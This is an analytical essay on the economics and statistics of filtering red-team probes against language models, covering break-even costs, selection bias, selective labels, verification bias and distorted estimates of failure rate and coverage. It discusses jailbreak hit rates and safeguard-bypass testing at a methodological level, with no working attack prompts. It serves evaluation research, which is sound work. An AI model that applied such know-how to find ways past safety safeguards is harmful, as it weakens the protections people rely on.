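The estimated saving depends heavily on the choice of baseline. Yang and colleagues cite a different study in which 15.32% of attacks on GPT-4 succeeded. At that rate, finding 121 violations without a filter would cost about $14.

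A fair test of the filter compares the same generator with and without it. In that test, a hit takes 4.2 queries without the filter and 1.9 with it, a saving of 2.3 queries, or about $0.04 at the paper's prices. At that rate, the filter recovers its setup cost of $48.35 after roughly 1,200 hits, ten times as many as in the comparison.

Even this estimate is probably too favourable to the filter. The $48 pays for one answer to each of 4,000 training prompts, at 1.2 cents per answer, but Yang and colleagues labelled each prompt from ten answers. They describe this procedure for GPT-3.5 and say they trained the other models' classifiers the same way. Ten answers per prompt would cost $480 at the GPT-4 price, so the total would exceed the $300 baseline. The filter would then save money only after about 12,000 hits.

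Elsewhere in the paper, Yang and colleagues put the cost of 4,000 labels at $32, although the price they give per query would make it $16. They use the $32 figure to choose the size of the training set for a team that wants 10,000 hits. They estimate that the whole job would cost $82.35 with 4,000 training prompts, $91 with 2,000 and $92.80 with 6,000. A team that wanted only 121 hits would have no reason to buy so many labels.

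### Cheap probes on a frontier model

GPT-4's prices and hit rates are out of date. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, gives hit rates for a current model on single harmful requests in seven languages. The model gave a harmful answer to 5.33% of requests through the developer API with no system prompt, and to 0.47% with the Claude.ai website's system prompt. Anthropic graded the answers strictly and ran both tests without the extra safeguards that protect the released product.

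*Behold Mythos!*, an article on the launch of the earlier Claude Fable 5, lists prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. At those prices, a 200-token probe with a 1,000-token answer would cost 5.2 cents. Suppose that an automated judge adds 0.8 cents, writing and scoring a candidate costs 0.1 cents, and the filter has a recall of 60% and a false-pass rate of 20%. Suppose also that training the surrogate takes 213 hits, the number that 4,000 random probes would produce through the API.

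| | API, no system prompt | Claude.ai system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 5.33% | 0.47% |
| Runs per hit without filter | 19 | 213 |
| Runs per hit with filter | 7 | 72 |
| Cost per hit without filter | $1.14 | $12.98 |
| Cost per hit with filter, before setup | $0.45 | $4.65 |
| Training probes needed for 213 hits | 4,000 | 45,400 |
| Setup cost | $244 | $2,770 |
| Hits needed to pay off the setup | about 350 | about 330 |

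The lower base rate makes the filter about twelve times as valuable per hit, but it also makes the training data about eleven times as expensive. The break-even point hardly moves. This is true in general. If the surrogate needs *P* training hits and candidates are cheap, the number of further hits needed to pay off the setup is

*H* = *P* / ((1 − *b*)(1 − *F*/*R*)).

To break even, a team whose filter has a recall three times its false-pass rate has to find about 1.5 times as many hits with the filter as it used to train the surrogate. This ratio doesn't depend on the resources each run takes, and it barely depends on the base rate when hits are rare. A better filter would bring the ratio closer to one, but never below it.

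The calculation assumes that the training hits have no value beyond training the filter. If they are also useful discoveries, the team would have paid for the unfiltered testing that found them anyway, so the filter starts saving money almost immediately. This is the case in Bayesian red teaming, where the training runs are also the search.

If half of DistillSeq's training prompts for GPT-4 were hits, as they were for GPT-3.5, the team already had 2,000 hits before it used the filter to look for 121 more. A team looking for new weaknesses might not have valued the first 2,000 much, though, because they came from existing sentences and well-known templates.

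### Long agent runs judged by experts

Testing an AI agent can cost thousands of times as much as asking a model a single question. In one of Anthropic's tests of its cybersecurity safeguards, an automated attacker can call the model up to 400 times to achieve one goal. If each call uses 10,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, a full run costs $60 at Fable 5's prices.

Anthropic's test checks automatically whether the attacker reached its goal. Without such a check, an expert may have to read the transcript. The seven experts in *Render Before Reading* cost about $139 an hour, so an hour of reading would bring the cost of a run to about $200. The table shows the cost per hit, excluding setup costs, for two filters with the same ratio of recall to false-pass rate, assuming that 1% of the candidates are hits.

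| | Software writes each candidate for $1 | An expert writes each candidate in an hour, for $139 |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | $20,100 | $33,900 |
| Recall 60%, false-pass rate 20% | $6,970 | $29,970 |
| Recall 30%, false-pass rate 10% | $7,130 | $53,130 |

When software writes the candidates, either filter saves about $13,000 per hit, and halving the recall adds only $160 to the cost. When experts write them, the better filter saves 12% and the other raises the cost by more than half. Both filters cut the number of probes run per hit from 100 to 34, so the difference in cost between them comes entirely from the expert-written candidates that the filter discards, including some that would have been hits.

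The setup cost is a bigger obstacle. Collecting even 20 hits to train the surrogate would take about 2,000 full runs and cost about $400,000, and the team would need to find another 30 hits to recover that. Most teams testing agents this way probably don't expect to find 50 hits in total. They could train a surrogate on something cheaper, such as a smaller model's runs or an automated judge's verdicts, but its predictions would be less reliable.

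### When there are almost no hits

The most serious failures are far rarer than one in 100. Cunningham and colleagues report how often people broke through four versions of Anthropic's safeguards against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted a finding as a high-risk vulnerability if a single attack method got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions. Language models checked each answer repeatedly against a list of criteria. An answer was detailed enough if it met at least half as many criteria as one from a model without safeguards.

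| Safeguard | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries per vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 53,000 |
| One check on the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 |
| Two-stage check | 569,000 | 5 | 114,000 |
| Two-stage check using activations | 198,000 | 1 | 198,000 |

These figures give an idea of the effort involved, but they are not base rates in the usual sense, because the testers refined their methods over many queries and a vulnerability had to work on several questions. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the last version, and the one vulnerability took 30 hours to discover.

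At $139 an hour, 1,736 hours would cost about $241,000. The 198,000 queries would cost about $12,000 at the six cents assumed above for a run and a judgement. Even a perfect filter could therefore save at most about 5% of the total, not counting any time testers spent reading failed answers. The testers worked under a bounty scheme, so Anthropic's actual spending was probably different, but labour would have to be far cheaper to change the conclusion.

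A filter would also have very few successful attacks to learn from, since the four versions together produced 21 vulnerabilities from almost 1.7 million queries. At the last version's rate, collecting 2,000 hits, the number in DistillSeq's training set, would take about 400 million queries. A surrogate could instead learn to predict how many of the judge's criteria an answer meets, much as Bayesian red teaming learns from scores that fall short of a hit. That would provide many more useful examples, but nobody has shown that partial successes predict complete ones.

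Outside testers of Claude Fable 5.1 had similar trouble finding hits. Anthropic reports that the company Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours testing the model's cybersecurity safeguards, sent more than 6,500 requests and reported 11 candidate breaks. At $139 an hour, each candidate would cost about $930 in labour. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and found that none contained a working attack produced by Fable 5.1 alone, although four had led to one with the help of a second, weaker model. The count could therefore be eleven, four or none, depending on the definition of a hit, and that definition would also affect what a surrogate learns.

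A second company, 10a Labs, ran more than 6,700 prompts and obtained nothing that an attacker could use as a weapon. An automated attacker from a third company, Gray Swan, got useful information on two of 200 questions, both of which also had legitimate uses. Quartz (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that governments and other outside testers spent thousands of hours on the earlier Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that works on most harmful requests in a field. A team training a filter to find such jailbreaks would have had no examples from those models.

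Filters are more useful for ordinary failures, such as the harmful answers in Anthropic's simpler test, which made up 5.33% of all answers. Those failures are common enough to provide training data, and software can write and judge the probes. For the rarest and most dangerous failures, the main expense is paying skilled people to think of new approaches, and a filter can't reduce that.

### A new version restarts the setup

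Part of a surrogate's training data goes out of date when the developer releases a new version of the target. In Anthropic's test of single requests through the API, the hit rate was 3.06% for Claude Fable 5 and 5.33% for Fable 5.1. Most of the difference between Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5, which was released between the two Fable models, came from questions about illegal drugs. A surrogate trained on either earlier model would probably score such questions too low for Fable 5.1.

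Old labels can also become wrong when the target becomes safer. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to difficult requests from real use and from human red-teamers, so some probes that were hits on Sol are no longer hits on Astra. Rerunning known jailbreaks from earlier testing, as OpenAI did with Astra, shows which of their labels still hold. OpenAI also ran new rounds of automated red-teaming with its latest attacking models. These produce different candidates, which the old surrogate may rank badly even where the target's behaviour hasn't changed.

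Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.1 on September 1. On that schedule, a team has less than three months to recover its setup cost. In the example of cheap API probes, it would have to find about 350 hits with the filter in that time, then start again with the next release.

A team may not have to train a new filter for each model, though. When Zymet and colleagues moved their exploiting filter from Mistral 7B to Llama-3-70B without new training data, it saved about 80% as many runs as a filter trained on Llama. Retraining saved another 1.7 runs per hit, or about ten cents at six cents a run. If retraining cost $244, as in the API example, it would pay for itself only after about 2,400 hits, so a team that needed fewer would save money by keeping the old filter.

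## How does selection bias enter the surrogate's training data?

A surrogate learns from probes that somebody chose, ran and judged, but it has to score the whole candidate pool. Selection bias is the error that results when those probes differ systematically from the pool. It can enter the training data in five ways. A team may balance the number of hits and non-hits, keep only prompts with clear-cut outcomes, draw prompts from a narrow source, learn only from probes that an earlier filter let through, or rely on labels that are out of date or wrong.

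DistillSeq's classifiers matched the target's behaviour 94% of the time in one test but only about two thirds of the time in another.

### Equal numbers of hits and non-hits

When hits are rare, a surrogate trained on a random sample may learn to predict "no hit" every time. A common remedy is to train on equal numbers of hits and non-hits, as Yang and colleagues did with 2,000 of each. The classifier then has to learn what distinguishes hits, but its scores, read as probabilities, overstate how likely a probe from the original pool is to be a hit.

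Suppose a pool of 10,000 probes contains 100 hits. A balanced training set uses all 100 hits and 100 of the 9,900 non-hits, so each non-hit represents 99 in the pool. If a certain kind of probe appears in the training set as ten hits and ten non-hits, the surrogate gives that kind a score of 50%. But the pool contains ten hits and about 990 non-hits of that kind, so the true chance is about 1%.

The general correction works on odds. If *s* is the surrogate's score, *t* the share of hits in the training data and *b* the base rate, then

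corrected odds = [*s* / (1 − *s*)] × [*b* / (1 − *b*)] ÷ [*t* / (1 − *t*)].

If the training data is balanced, *t* is one half and the last term equals 1. At a base rate of 1%, a score of 50% then gives odds of 1 × 1/99, or a probability of 1%.

| Score after balanced training | True chance if base rate is 10% | If base rate is 1% | If base rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
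| 90% | 50% | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| 99% | 92% | 50% | 9% |

The correction doesn't change the order of the scores, so a filter that runs the top-ranked tenth of probes works the same with or without it. The correction does matter for a filter with a fixed cut-off and for a team that uses the scores to plan its budget. At a base rate of 1%, a team that runs 1,000 probes with uncorrected scores of 90% should expect about 83 hits, not 900.

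All this assumes that the hits in the training data resemble the hits in the pool, and that the non-hits resemble the pool's non-hits. If either assumption fails, a formula based on the base rate alone can't correct the scores.

### Only clear-cut prompts

The successful prompts in DistillSeq's training data all drew toxic answers in at least seven of ten runs. Yang and colleagues say only that the other 2,000 prompts did not draw toxic answers, which could mean never or in up to six of ten runs. If it means never, the training data left out prompts that succeed in one to six of ten runs. If it means up to six, the surrogate learned to reject prompts that succeed more often than not.

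Borderline prompts probably differ from the rest, so leaving them out can bias the surrogate's training data. *The Instability of Safety* ran 876 harmful requests 20 times each and called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of the 20 answers got the same label (refused, partly complied or complied). Of the 112 requests about copyrighted material, 89% were unstable, compared with 22% of those about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. Copyright requests also had the highest rate of full compliance, at 45.9%, and a team that kept only stable requests would discard most of them.

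Requests with several sentences were also somewhat less stable, and requests with openly harmful words were somewhat more stable, so dropping the unstable ones would tilt the training set toward short, blunt requests.

### Familiar attacks, one language, one kind of harm

Training prompts usually come from wherever they are easy to get. DistillSeq took its sentences from one collection of web text, and its six templates were the most popular on a website where users vote for them. Popular templates are the ones a developer is most likely to have blocked since. DistillSeq's judge also limited the surrogate to one type of harm, toxic language.

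Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much testing a classifier on prompts from its training datasets can inflate its score. The study used the activations of four language models to tell malicious prompts from harmless ones, with 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. The usual test holds back some prompts from each dataset. Fomin also held back whole datasets, one at a time. On Llama 3.1 8B, AUC (the chance that a classifier ranks a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one) dropped from 0.996 in the usual test to 0.912 on the held-back datasets. The share of pairs ranked in the wrong order therefore rose from 0.4% to 8.8%.

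The classifiers had partly learned to recognise the datasets. Eleven of the 17 datasets (counting two closely related ones as one) were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so anything that identified the dataset, such as the layout of an email, also predicted the label. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time. Balancing the classes and reweighting the prompts did not close the gap, which is unsurprising because neither adds the missing kinds of prompt. Fomin's classifiers judge prompts rather than predict hits, but a surrogate could similarly learn to recognise one generator's prompts if most of its training hits came from that generator.

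Guard models, which screen prompts for danger, seem to have a similar weakness. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten of them and reported a 57.2% drop in performance on new prompts that weren't from any public benchmark.

Language can cause the same problem. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) warns that a guard model can do well in English and much worse in other languages because its training never covered them. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) tested 61 configurations of closed models in ten languages and found that 22 were more vulnerable in English than in languages with few online resources, so a team can't fix the problem by assuming that other languages are always riskier. A surrogate trained only in English can't learn which pattern its target follows.

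### Probes the filter never runs

A filter that keeps learning gets new labels only for the probes it lets through, so a wrong rejection can go uncorrected. This is called the selective labels problem. D'Amour explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (2025) that the data for evaluating a new decision system come from the system it is meant to improve.

Lenders know this problem well, because they find out whether an applicant repays only if they grant the loan. A repaid loan corresponds to a probe that elicits harmful output, and a refused application to a probe that is filtered out and never run. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) studied a company that made small loans in Spain and had approved 1,967 applications at random. Among the borrowers it had accepted in the normal way, 61% repaid, compared with 34% of those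 it had approved at random.

Kozodoi and colleagues also simulated a lender that retrained its scoring model over 500 rounds, always on accepted applicants. Tests on past accepted applicants suggested a default rate of 1.4% among those the model rated safest, but the rate among new applicants it rated safest was about 21%.

Selection bias can go unnoticed when a model is evaluated only on data it helped collect. Chien, Roberts and Ustun (2023), in *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems*, simulated a lender whose first training data contained no successful borrowers from a group that made up 15% of applicants. The lender then rejected everyone in that group in every round. On the data it had collected, the lender's model had an AUC of 0.811, slightly better than the 0.795 of a model that started with representative data. On the whole population, its AUC was 0.660, compared with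 0.756 for the other model.

Retraining can make the error worse. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove this in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* with an example that is easy to adapt to red-teaming. Suppose that every probe would succeed, and that 10% are of kind A and 90% of kind B. The surrogate has a single setting, zero or higher, that raises its score for A and lowers its score for B. If it were trained on results for all the probes, the best setting would be zero, which treats both kinds alike. But at any setting above zero, the filter passes only A probes. These all succeed, so retraining raises the setting to its maximum, where the surrogate predicts with the highest confidence possible that B probes will fail.

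The standard correction for an unrepresentative sample is to give more weight to underrepresented kinds of case, but this can't help with kinds the filter never lets through. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard corrections often fail here even when the data include everything that influenced the selection.

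Guessing the missing labels helps only a little. Kozodoi and colleagues compared nine methods on the Spanish loans, and the best lowered the default rate among accepted applicants from 23.9% to 22.1%. Treating every rejected applicant as a defaulter raised the rate to 31.4%. The equivalent in red-teaming would be to add every discarded probe to the training data as a non-hit.

Adaptive selection can distort rankings as well as averages. *Addressing Selection Bias in Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined a service that gave each of 125 students ten of 52 reading questions, chosen to suit the student's ability. The difficulty ranking estimated from their answers barely matched the ranking from a large unbiased dataset (a rank correlation of 0.09). Strong students had mostly received hard questions, and their correct answers made those questions look easy.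 With only about 24 answers per question, though, some of the mismatch must be due to chance.

### A feedback loop in three rounds

In an invented example, a generator writes two kinds of probe, A and B, and 10% of each would be hits. The team first runs 40 of each and gets four hits from A, as expected, but only one from B. (The chance of getting one hit or none is about 8%, so this is unlucky but not extraordinary.) The surrogate estimates a hit rate of 10% for A and 2.5% for B, and the filter runs a kind only if its estimated hit rate is at least 5%.

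In each of the next three rounds, the generator writes 400 probes of each kind. The filter passes all 400 of kind A, which produce 40 hits, and rejects all 400 of kind B.

| | A: hits / runs so far | Estimate for A | B: hits / runs so far | Estimate for B | Estimate for B if rejected probes count as non-hits | B hits missed so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 / 40 | 10% | 1 / 40 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 0 |
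| Round 1 | 44 / 440 | 10% | 1 / 40 | 2.5% | 0.23% | 40 |
| Round 2 | 84 / 840 | 10% | 1 / 40 | 2.5% | 0.12% | 80 |
| Round 3 | 124 / 1,240 | 10% | 1 / 40 | 2.5% | 0.08% | 120 |

The estimate for B never changes, because the filter rejects every later B probe. If the team counts those rejected probes as non-hits, the estimate instead falls to almost zero, and one unlucky sample looks like a firm result based on 1,240 probes.

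The filtered rounds have a hit rate of 10%, the same as the whole pool, so the filter has not improved on the pool's hit rate, and it has missed half of the 240 hits. The team would probably think that the filter was working, because the first 80 probes had a hit rate of only 6.25%.

If B had by chance produced eight hits in its first 40 runs, the filter would have run 400 more, and the estimate would have dropped from 20% to about 11% in one round. A filter like this corrects overestimates but not underestimates, unless it also runs some rejected probes at random.

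### Labels from an old target or a mistaken judge

A label records how one version of the target behaved and how one judge rated that behavior. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives results for the same 224 Korean red-team prompts on two generations of a language model. About 133 prompts (59.4%) succeeded on the older model and about 27 (12.1%) on its successor. Even if all 27 had also succeeded on the older model, 106 of the 133 earlier successes (80%) would have the wrong label for the new one.

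Because the filter would keep passing old hits and rejecting old non-hits, a team would soon notice hits that no longer worked but would be much slower to notice non-hits that had become hits.

Judges make mistakes even on current answers. Yang and colleagues tested their judge, Perspective API, on 1,000 human-written comments, and it was right 92.3% of the time. That accuracy may be too low when hits are rare. Suppose 1% of a target's answers are harmful, and the judge mislabels 7.7% of the harmful answers and 7.7% of the harmless ones. It would flag about 85 of every 1,000 answers, of which only nine would be harmful. A surrogate trained on these labels would mostly learn to predict the judge's false positives.

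High agreement between judges can be misleading for the same reason. Broadwater and Broadwater scored the same Qwen answers in two ways, which agreed 98.8% of the time when the model had safety instructions. Nearly all of the answers were safe, so high agreement was likely by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.39.

Labeling errors that fall mainly on one kind of probe can also start the feedback loop. In an example from Chien and colleagues, 70% of one group would succeed, but the labels miss 40% of those successes. The recorded success rate is then 42%, and a model that predicts success only above 50% rejects the whole group. More accurate labeling later wouldn't help, because the rejected group would get no new labels.

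### Why did DistillSeq's agreement drop?

Agreement is the share of prompts for which the surrogate's prediction matches the label from the target's answers. Yang and colleagues measured it in three ways.

| Test prompts | Target | Classifier | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 prompts selected like the training set | GPT-3.5 | DeBERTa | 94.0% |
| 1,000 random toxic sentences from the same collection | GPT-3.5 | Average of the distilled models | About 70% |
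| 1,000 Wikipedia comments | Four models | DeBERTa | 66.65% on average |

The random sentences probably contained a different mix of hits and non-hits, but that can't explain much of the drop to 70%. If the first test was balanced like the training set, 94% agreement is the average of the accuracy on hits and the accuracy on non-hits. Neither accuracy can be more than 100%, so both must be at least 88%, and changing only the mix couldn't push agreement below that.

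Borderline prompts are a better explanation, because the labels for the random sentences did not depend on the ten-run rule. If a prompt succeeds 60% of the time, even a perfect surrogate will match its label only 60% of the time.

It is less clear whether this accounts for the whole 24-point drop. In *The Instability of Safety*, single answers from Llama 3.1 8B at a temperature of 1 agreed 90.3% of the time with the label based on many answers, a loss of about ten percentage points. But those were plain requests to a different model, and DistillSeq's templates may well have produced more borderline cases.

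The source also changed with the Wikipedia comments, so the surrogate's narrow training data are an obvious possible cause. Yang and colleagues suggest overfitting, the randomness of the answers, and the lack of access to the targets' internal states.

The mix of hits and non-hits may matter more in this test. Before training, the four classifiers agreed with the four targets only 13% to 35% of the time. If their guesses were unrelated to the labels, agreement could not be lower than the share of the rarer class, apart from sampling error, so the rarer class (presumably the hits) made up at most about 17% of the comments on every target. Always predicting "no hit" would have agreed with the labels at least 83% of the time, while the trained classifiers agreed only 52% to 72% of the time.

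The classifiers were probably predicting far too many hits because they had been trained on equal numbers of hits and non-hits. Correcting for the base rate might have raised agreement considerably, even if they had learned nothing more about Wikipedia comments.

The study can't separate these causes, because it changed several things at once and doesn't report how many hits each test contained. Labelling the same 1,000 prompts once from a single answer and once from ten would have isolated the effect of randomness. That comparison still wouldn't reveal the judge's errors, because Perspective API labelled both the training and test data, so a surrogate that copied its mistakes would be scored as correct. The feedback loop did not contribute, because DistillSeq never retrains its surrogate.

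### Does the bias matter if the team only wants hits?

A team that only wants hits could argue that most of this doesn't matter, because it needs a ranking with plenty of hits near the top rather than accurate probabilities, and it will run every probe that passes anyway. The loan study gives this argument some support, since five of the nine corrections that Kozodoi and colleagues tested did worse overall than ignoring the rejected applicants.

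The reply also partly holds in the three-round example. Kind A produces one hit per ten runs, and kind B would too. If all hits are equally useful and generating candidates takes almost no resources, the team loses nothing by never running B. But if B's true hit rate were 20%, the team would be using twice as many runs per hit as necessary.

More importantly, hits usually aren't interchangeable. If B is in another language or concerns another type of harm, fixing the cause of A's hits may not prevent B's. Once the developer has fixed A, the filter has no useful probes left to select, although B still succeeds one time in ten. Chien and colleagues describe the same risk in drug discovery, where chemists also want only hits. A model trained on known drugs may keep giving low scores to promising molecules that look different, so nobody tests them.

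The reply does not hold at all if someone later uses the filtered results to estimate how often the target fails or what kinds of failure it has.

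## How does filtering distort estimates of failure rate and coverage?

Suppose a team generates 100,000 probes, of which 1% would be hits. Its filter has a recall of 60% and a false-pass rate of 2%, a ratio of 30, about ten times better than DistillSeq's with most generators. (The figures are invented.)

| | Hits | Non-hits | Total | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter passes; target runs them | 600 | 1,980 | 2,580 | 23.3% |
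| Discard pile | 400 | 97,020 | 97,420 | 0.41% |
| Candidate pool | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 | 1% |

The team can truthfully report a hit rate of 23.3%, but that is 23 times the base rate, and the filter discarded 400 probes that would have elicited harmful output.

Filtering can also distort comparisons over time. Suppose the developer releases a safer version that halves the base rate to 0.5%, while the team improves its filter and halves the false-pass rate to 1%. The filter now passes 300 hits and 995 non-hits, so the reported hit rate is 23.2%, almost unchanged even though the base rate has halved.

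### Different pools, same results

The 2,580 results would look exactly the same if the discard pile contained no hits at all, or thousands.

| Hits in the discard pile | Base rate | Recall | False-pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% | 100% | 1.99% |
| 400 | 1% | 60% | 2.00% |
| 2,400 | 3% | 20% | 2.04% |
| 11,400 | 12% | 5% | 2.25% |

In every row, the team runs 2,580 probes and finds 600 hits. The rows differ only in what the discard pile contains. The team can estimate the false-pass rate fairly well if it knows that hits are rare, since nearly all of the pool must then be non-hits, but it learns almost nothing about recall.

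The results alone show only that the base rate is between 0.6%, if none of the discarded probes are hits, and 98%, if all of them are. If we assume the filter does no worse than random choice, the upper limit falls to 23.3%.

The team could estimate the number of hits among the discarded probes from the surrogate's own predictions. If the surrogate gave those probes an average hit probability of 0.1%, they should contain about 97 hits, which would put recall at 86%. But this estimate depends on the surrogate being accurate on probes where nobody has checked it, and its training data may have been biased. A recall figure from an earlier test set has a similar weakness, because it holds only if the test probes resemble the current pool.

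### Verification bias

Medical researchers have the same problem when they evaluate a screening test. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy, which shows whether a man has cancer, only if his PSA is above a threshold such as 4 ng/ml, so researchers have little information about cancer in men below it. The PSA level corresponds to the surrogate's score and the biopsy to running the probe.

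In practice, some patients with a negative test get the definitive test anyway, which makes the bias harder to notice. Suppose the red team also ran a random 1% of the probes its filter discarded, 974 in all, and found four hits. If it pooled all the runs, it would calculate a recall of 600/604, or 99%, when the true value is 60%, and a false-pass rate of 1,980/2,950, or 67%, when the true value is 2%.

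*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes both errors in the same directions. When doctors verify mainly positive results, a study overestimates sensitivity (the medical term for recall) and underestimates specificity (the share of healthy people who test negative, or 100% minus the false-pass rate).

*Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* explains a long-standing correction by Begg and Greenes, which uses the proportions of sick and healthy people among verified patients to calculate the expected numbers among unverified ones. By the same method, four hits in a sample of 974 discarded probes would imply about 400 among all the discarded probes. This works here because the sample was random. If testers had picked discarded probes that looked suspicious, they would probably have found more than four hits, and the estimate would be too high. If they had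 run no discarded probes, they could not have made this estimate at all. Even with a random sample, the estimate rests on only four hits, and the PSA paper finds such corrections inadequate when there are few known false negatives.

Researchers often overlook this bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found verification bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals, and another that found unrecognised verification bias in 26% of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980. These reviews are old, but *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) still describes the problem as frequent.

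A safety test of two language models has a mild form of this distortion. In *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1*, Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues (2025) ran the same 1,260 probes on a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3-mini and on the 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. GPT-3.5 judged the answers, and the researchers checked by hand every answer it labelled "unsafe" or "unknown". They confirmed 15 unsafe answers from o3-mini (1.2%) and 151 from DeepSeek-R1 (12.0%). They did not check the answers labelled "safe", because there were too many, and they acknowledge that they may have missed some unsafe ones.

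The missed answers could raise the unsafe count proportionally more for o3-mini, the safer model. OpenAI's safeguards had blocked 565 of its 1,236 "safe" cases before the model answered, which leaves 671 unchecked answers, compared with 1,096 for DeepSeek-R1. If 2% of each model's unchecked answers were unsafe, o3-mini's unsafe total would rise from 15 to about 28 and DeepSeek-R1's from 151 to about 173. DeepSeek-R1 would still be clearly less safe, but it would have about six times as many unsafe answers as o3-mini instead of ten times as many.

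### A bias in the other direction

Filtering usually makes the measured hit rate too high. A search that uses its results so far to choose what to test next can also make an average too low.

In the smallest example, a category of probes has a true hit rate of 50%. The team runs one probe from it, and a second only if the first is a hit.

| First run | Second run | Probability | Recorded hit rate |
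|---|---|---|---|
| Miss | None | 50% | 0% |
| Hit | Miss | 25% | 50% |
| Hit | Hit | 25% | 100% |

The expected recorded rate is 0.5 × 0% + 0.25 × 50% + 0.25 × 100% = 37.5%. A hit on the first run leads to another run, which can lower the average, but a miss ends the testing, so no later run can raise it. For a true rate *p*, the expected average is *p*(1 + *p*)/2, which is only slightly more than half the true rate when hits are rare. A category with a true rate of 1% would average about 0.5%.

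Nie, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, prove that the effect is general. In their simplest case, an analyst samples two options once each and gives the third draw to whichever did better, with ties going to option 1. If the true rates are μ₁ and μ₂, the average for option 1 has a bias of

−½ μ₁(1 − μ₁)μ₂.

With μ₁ at 50% and μ₂ at 100%, option 1 gets another draw only after a hit, and the bias is −12.5 percentage points, as in the table.

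Their theorem covers any number of options and rounds, under two conditions. First, for a given number of draws from an option, a better record must never make the rule less likely to pick it. Second, when the rule doesn't pick an option, that option's exact results must not affect which other option it picks. Many common methods meet both conditions, including Thompson sampling, which Zymet and colleagues use in their adaptive filter. The bias disappears only if the number of draws from an option doesn't depend on that option's results.

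In simulations, Nie and colleagues compared a greedy rule, which always picks the option with the best average so far, with one that also favours options it has rarely tried. With the second rule, the bias for the best option soon vanished, but the weaker options stayed underestimated. With the greedy rule, even the best option stayed underestimated, because the search could settle on a worse one. The earlier three-round example is an extreme case, in which the estimate for kind B stuck at 2.5% when the true rate was 10%.

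The direction of the error also depends on how the team adds up its results. Suppose the search covers 100 categories, half with a true rate of 50% and half with 10%. It tests each category once, and again only if the first run gets a hit. On average, it makes 130 runs and gets 43 hits.

| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| True average of the 100 categories | 30% |
| Average of the 100 recorded rates | 21.5% |
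| All hits divided by all runs | 33.1% |

Averaging the failure rates measured in each category underestimates the true average, because some categories had too few failures in their first run by chance and never got a second. Dividing total failures by total runs overestimates it, because categories with high failure rates got more of the runs.

The theorem assumes that each draw from a category is random. A surrogate breaks this assumption if, within each category, it also picks the probes it rates most likely to elicit harmful output. This selection raises the recorded rate, while the unequal stopping lowers it. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel, and the team can't tell from the final percentage which is larger.

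### What does "coverage" mean?

Red-teamers also report coverage, which is meant to show how thorough the testing was. Coverage has three meanings, and a filter affects each differently.

| Sense of coverage | What the team needs to know | How a filter can reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all hits found | How many hits are in the discard pile | By rejecting hits |
| Share of risk categories or feature combinations exercised | A list of them, and which ones the runs included | By passing few or no probes from some of them |
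| Share of failure types seen | How many types nobody has seen yet | By rejecting every probe that would reveal a type |

For a single pool, the share of hits found is the filter's recall, 60% in the example. Recall does not count hits that the generator never wrote. If the generator writes only in English, the filter could have a recall of 100% and the search would still miss every failure in other languages.

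Coverage of categories and combinations is the easiest kind to measure. Arrieta and colleagues ensured it by including three probes for each of the 420 combinations of six writing styles, five persuasion techniques and 14 safety categories. If a filter passed 2.58% of those 1,260 probes, as in the example, about 33 would run, covering at most 8% of the combinations. With a much larger pool, the filtered probes could cover every combination and the results could still be badly misleading.

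Suppose the 100,000 probes are split equally among ten risk categories, each with 100 hits. The filter passes every hit in six categories and none in the other four, so overall recall is still 60%. It also passes 1,980 non-hits, 198 from each category.

| | True base rate | Probes run per category | Hits per category | Reported hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six categories | 1% | 298 | 100 | 33.6% |
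| Four categories | 1% | 198 | 0 | 0% |

The team has tested all ten categories, so it can report 100% coverage in this sense. It would also conclude that four categories are much safer than the rest, although all ten have the same base rate. The 198 runs were clean because the filter had already removed every probe that would have succeeded. If the probes had been drawn at random, the clean runs would have been reasonable evidence of safety, since 198 random probes from a category with a 1% base rate would all be clean only 14% of the time.

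### Estimating what nobody has seen

Under certain assumptions, statisticians can estimate the share of failure types seen without knowing the total, using the number of types that have turned up only once or twice.

Suppose the 600 hits in the example belong to 40 failure types, of which 12 appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next hit will be of a new type is the number of types seen once divided by the number of hits:

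12 / 600 = 2%.

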